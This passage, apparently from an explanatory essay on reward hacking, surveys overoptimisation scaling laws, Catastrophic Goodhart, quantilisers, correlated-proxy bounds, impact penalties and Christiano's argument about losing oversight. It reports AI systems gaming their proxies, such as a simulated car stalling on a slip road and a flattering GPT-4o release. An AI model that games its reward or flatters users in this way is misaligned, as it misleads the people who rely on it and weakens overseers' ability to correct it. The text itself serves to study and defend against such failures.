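where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. By this formula, a team that overshoots the best divergence by a factor of about seven loses the entire gain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length didn't cure the problem and may have made it worse.

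A divergence penalty can fail completely if the proxy occasionally makes enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that when errors are *light-tailed* (very large ones are extremely rare), relaxing the penalty can produce arbitrarily high true utility. When errors are *heavy-tailed*, some policies get arbitrarily high proxy reward but are no more useful than the reference model.

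Suppose the reference model gives a certain worthless answer once in a million times, and training raises this to once in a hundred. The divergence from the reference model is only about 0.08, because the other 99 per cent of answers hardly change. If the proxy overrates the worthless answer by 1,000 points, the average score rises by 10, far more than the penalty of 0.08 at a weight of 1. If errors instead follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a one-in-a-million error is only about 4.8 points. The average score then rises by less than 0.05, which is smaller than the penalty. Kwa and colleagues examined reward models whose errors appeared to be light-tailed, as in the second case, but they warn that the errors of future sources of reward may not be.

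A *quantiliser*, which the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits how much more likely any action can become. It ranks the actions of a trusted source by their proxy score, then chooses at random from the top fraction $q$. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before, so for any kind of harm $h$ that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[h] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{trusted}}[h]$$

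If one in 10,000 patches from trusted engineers would cause a serious failure, choosing from the top 1 per cent raises the risk to at most one in 100, and choosing from the top 10 per cent raises it to at most one in 1,000. These limits hold even if nobody knows what the failure would be. The worthless answer in the previous example could become at most 100 times as common, rather than 10,000 times.

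A quantiliser can't choose anything the trusted source would never do, and it inherits that source's mistakes. Its guarantee also weakens over a series of decisions, because two separate choices from the top 1 per cent could make a harmful combination 10,000 times as likely. Best-of-n sampling is bounded in a similar way, since keeping the best of 100 answers makes no answer more than 100 times as likely.

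For systems that take many steps, comparing individual actions may miss the danger, because small changes to each action can lead to very different situations. *Correlated Proxies* therefore compares how often two policies take each action in each situation. In a traffic simulation, a car that exploited its reward stopped indefinitely on the slip road, which human drivers hardly ever do. If the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of $\rho$ under the base policy, then

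$$\frac{\Delta J_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta J_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Each $\Delta J$ is a gain over the base policy, each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a reward under that policy, and $\chi^2$ measures how far behaviour has moved. $\chi^2$ is 1 if the new policy spends all its time on things that took up half of the base policy's time, in the same relative proportions, and 4 if they took up a fifth. With a correlation of 0.6 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation, a policy with $\chi^2 = 1$ gains at least 0.33 standard deviations of true reward. With $\chi^2 = 4$, the lower bound is −1, so the new policy might be worse than the base policy.

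*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, gives the weight of the resulting penalty as $\sigma_{\text{proxy}}\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. The penalty shrinks to zero as $\rho$, the correlation between proxy and true reward, approaches 1. Estimating $\rho$ requires some measurements of true reward, but far fewer than training would.

### How far more data can take a proxy

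Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much divergence a given amount of preference data can support. They prove that in a simplified model, the gain in true reward $\Delta$ satisfies

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the limit on divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data, $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation has nothing to gain and may do harm. Extra data helps slowly. If $p$ is 0.1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit by only about half, and the divergence limit should rise from roughly 5 to 11.

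Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold-standard reward model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best achievable gold score grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained about 95 to 99 per cent of the variation. A plain logarithm fit almost as well in several tests, but a straight line fit far worse. The result held with noisy labels and with two ways of selecting answers.

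The experiment selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already produced rather than training a policy, so it can't show how well a divergence limit would restrain an agent that discovers new strategies during training. Aouad and colleagues also found the best stopping point by using the gold model, which a company doesn't have.

More importantly for omitted goals, these studies examine a proxy that is wrong because its data are limited. Their gold model scores everything that counts in the experiment. If human raters can't see that an answer will make someone lonelier next year, collecting more ratings won't add that information. A team that followed the formula could then collect more data, relax its divergence limit and do more damage. Combining several reward models has the same weakness because, as Neth notes, all the proxies in a set can omit the same thing.

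### Penalising side effects

An *impact penalty* discourages a system from changing the world more than its task requires. The difficulty is defining impact without listing everything people care about. *Attainable utility preservation* does this by asking how an action affects the system's ability to pursue other goals. A common version of its reward is

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

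Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is how well the system could achieve an auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The $N$ auxiliary goals don't have to describe human values, and designers can generate them at random. The absolute value makes the penalty apply to gaining abilities as well as losing them, so it also discourages a system from collecting money or permissions it doesn't need.

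Suppose the robot that moves boxes earns one extra point by taking a short cut through a vase, and breaking the vase reduces what the robot could achieve on one of four auxiliary goals by 8. If the other three goals are unaffected, the penalty is $2\lambda$, so the robot goes round the vase if $\lambda$ is above 0.5. The designer doesn't have to mention vases, but at least one auxiliary goal has to depend on the vase being intact.

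The penalty also discourages large changes that people want, such as a cure for a disease. Doing nothing is a poor standard of comparison for an agent in charge of a failing electricity grid. The penalty also misses some losses: if a chatbot makes its users lonelier but remains just as able to achieve its auxiliary goals, the penalty is zero.

Impact penalties are most promising against physical damage and excessive access, because these harms tend to reduce future options. They protect soft goals much less.

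### The limits of repairing one proxy at a time

Companies often wait until an omission causes a problem, then fix it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in the 2019 essay *What failure looks like* that this will eventually stop working. Machine learning makes it easier to achieve what people can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, but doesn't help as much with what they want, such as fewer actual crimes. For a while, people can notice the difference and improve the measure. As systems become more complex, people can no longer work out the right fix unaided, so they rely on optimised systems for that too, and those systems also pursue measurable targets.

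Several repairs have succeeded, such as the new label for the medical software, Pinterest's correction for less regular users and OpenAI's withdrawal of its flattering version of GPT-4o. Other repairs took much longer. Facebook, for example, ranked political posts by predicted comments and shares for about three years before it stopped.

In each successful case, somebody had evidence from something the system wasn't optimising for, such as health records, the retention of one group of users, or complaints from people who found a chatbot's behaviour odd. The harm was also reversible, at least for the company. Christiano's argument concerns systems for which such evidence is missing or too complicated to understand, so these successes don't refute it. The record also omits any failures that no one noticed.

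The software company that doubled its output shows signs of the dependence Christiano describes. People there reviewed a smaller share of code changes while automated review became routine. AI reviewers may well find more faults than tired people do, but a company that judges them by how many faults they report has another proxy to maintain, and fewer people who know the code well enough to see what that proxy omits. The argument is strongest for work like this, where AI systems produce the output and also supply most of the evidence about its quality. It is much weaker for a hospital programme that can check its results against patients' blood tests.

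### Knowing when to stop or revise

The clearest reason to stop optimising is that results on an independent check get worse while the proxy improves. A monthly blind review of a small random sample can serve as that check, if its results are never used in training. Results that stop improving are also a warning, particularly if the system's behaviour is still changing, because further optimisation then carries risk without visible benefit.

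When there is no independent check, the team has to judge from the optimisation itself. The team should be suspicious if each gain in the score requires a larger change in behaviour than the last, or if the best-scoring outputs look unlike anything in the trusted records. An unfamiliar output may be a real improvement, so someone should examine it before the system learns to produce more like it. If nobody can explain why it scores so well, the team should return to the last version of the system they understood.

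An objective can also need revision when nothing has gone wrong, because an attribute that used to be plentiful may have become scarce. A team should therefore review the objective's weights and limits after large changes in the system, its users or its abilities, as well as after complaints.

The longer harm takes to appear, the more gradually a team should roll out a change. If damage to a community takes four months to show, the team should test a new ranking system on a small group of users for at least four months before giving it to everyone, even if the first week looks good. For irreversible harm, such as a widespread blackout, waiting for evidence is too late, so the team has to set the limit before the system runs.
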